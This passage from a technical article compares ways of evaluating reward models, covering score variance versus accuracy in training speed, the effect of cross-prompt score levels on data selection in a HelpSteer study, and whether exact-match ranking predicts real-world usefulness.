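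Multiplying the flat model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Rescaling doesn't help when a reward model already spreads its scores widely, but only over completions that the language model almost never writes. So training with the same reward model can be fast for one language model and slow for another. The proof gives a minimum training time proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times longer.

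To test this, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard and trained five others to imitate it. They varied the share of training pairs that came from Pythia 2.8B, the language model they later wanted to improve. The rest came from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Training pairs from Pythia | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's completions |
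|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on Pythia's completions and −0.51 on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Several of the imperfect reward models improved Pythia faster at first than ArmoRM did, though their gains levelled off sooner.

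The negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth model, which the team built to make the point. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's completions rank the other five models in the same order, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. It does show that accuracy on other models' completions can mislead. The reward model trained without any of Pythia's completions was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the Pythia completions it had to score.

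*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found no consistent benefit from testing on the trained model's own completions. Differences between the reward models can explain both results. Flipped labels probably damage a reward model's accuracy on all kinds of text, so any completions will show the damage. Reward models trained on different text can be good on one kind and bad on another, so the choice of test completions matters more.

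A reward model with high variance can also work poorly if it is inaccurate. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. Scores from RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, rose the most during training, but the gold score didn't rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. Which reward model worked best depended on the language model.

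### Choosing data across prompts

No measure in this comparison changes when all of a reward model's scores for one prompt shift by the same amount, but such a shift can change which answers a developer selects as data. Suppose a reward model gives the egg answers 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and four answers to a tax question 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. A developer who keeps the top three of the eight gets egg answers A and B and the best tax answer. If the tax scores were all 3 points higher, the developer would get three tax answers and no egg answers. Pairwise accuracy, best-of-N accuracy and exact match would be the same in both cases. Bradley-Terry training doesn't prevent such a shift because it doesn't fix the overall level of the scores.

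*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes a test for this use. The test pools completions from many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and reports the average human rating of those kept. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

They used the test to compare small reward models that differed only in what they had learned about the level of scores. The training data were 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four completions that people had rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. A reward model's squared error on such a prompt has two parts:

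$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j}(e_j - \bar e)^2 \;+\; \bar e^{\,2}$$

Here $e_j$ is the difference between the score and the rating of completion $j$, and $\bar e$ is the average of the four differences. If the ratings are 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the first part is zero because the gaps between the scores match the gaps between the ratings. The second part is 1 because the scores are one point too low on average.

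The researchers trained one version of the reward model on both parts, a second on the first part alone, and a third on both parts but with each prompt's average rating replaced by another prompt's. They trained each version five times at two sizes, then had it select 30% of the completions for 1,123 new prompts.

At the larger size, 1.7 billion parameters, the version that ignored the averages ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the version with the correct averages. But the completions selected by the version with the correct averages had an average rating 0.118 points higher (uncertainty range 0.072 to 0.160). They were also rated 0.111 points higher than those selected by the version with the wrong averages. The smaller models gave similar results, and the version with the correct averages selected higher-rated completions in every matched run.

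Someone choosing between the two HelpSteer models by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse one for selecting data. But their accuracy differed by only 0.8 percentage points, so this doesn't show that accurate reward models select worse data in general. In another experiment, with training pairs from HelpSteer2, the version with the correct averages did better on both measures.

A second experiment changed only the level of the scores. For each prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated 12 extra completions and subtracted their average score from the score of each of the four rated completions. This is a natural way to correct for prompts that get high scores whatever the answer, and it can't change how the completions for a prompt are ranked. They tried it on six public reward models with 378 HelpSteer prompts.

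| Selection | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.83 |
| Top 30% by original score | 3.20–3.33 |
| Top 30% by human rating | 3.73 |

The correction lowered the average rating of the selected completions for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the worst affected, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it replaced half the selection. For two judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the average fell by 0.10 and 0.22 points. Some prompts do have better completions than others, and the subtraction removes that information along with any error.

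The researchers also calculated how much each kind of mistake lowered the average rating. Dividing the places better between prompts, while keeping the order within each prompt, could have raised the average by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06. Each completion had one human rater, so some of this shortfall is noise that no reward model could remove. Even so, the within-prompt measures cover the smaller part of the problem.

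Better selection may not lead to a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used DPO to train one small model on data selected by the original scores and another on data selected by the corrected scores. Both models beat the untrained model in only 50% to 51% of comparisons, and the judges had no clear preference between them. Since neither dataset had much effect, the experiment was too weak to settle whether better selection helps.

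### Exact match as a predictor

None of these studies tests separately whether exact match predicts how well a reward model works in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compares many measures on five completions but leaves out exact match. Wen and colleagues report exact match for CheemsBench, but they discuss the correlation with best-of-32 results only for the benchmark as a whole. Most of RewardBench 2 has no full ranking to match.

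A higher exact match is therefore no evidence that a reward model will work better in use. Its close agreement with pairwise accuracy on CheemsBench doesn't establish how well exact match predicts performance in use. If two measures have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and one has a correlation of 0.75 with the results, the other's correlation with the results could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.92.

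Exact match may well be a worse predictor for best-of-N sampling, because it also counts mistakes below first place. But together with pairwise accuracy, it shows whether mistakes are concentrated on a few prompts, which might matter in training. Testing exact match as a predictor would need no new labels or training runs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* already scored five completions per prompt with ten reward models and measured the results of using each model, so the test would only require counting the fully correct orders.
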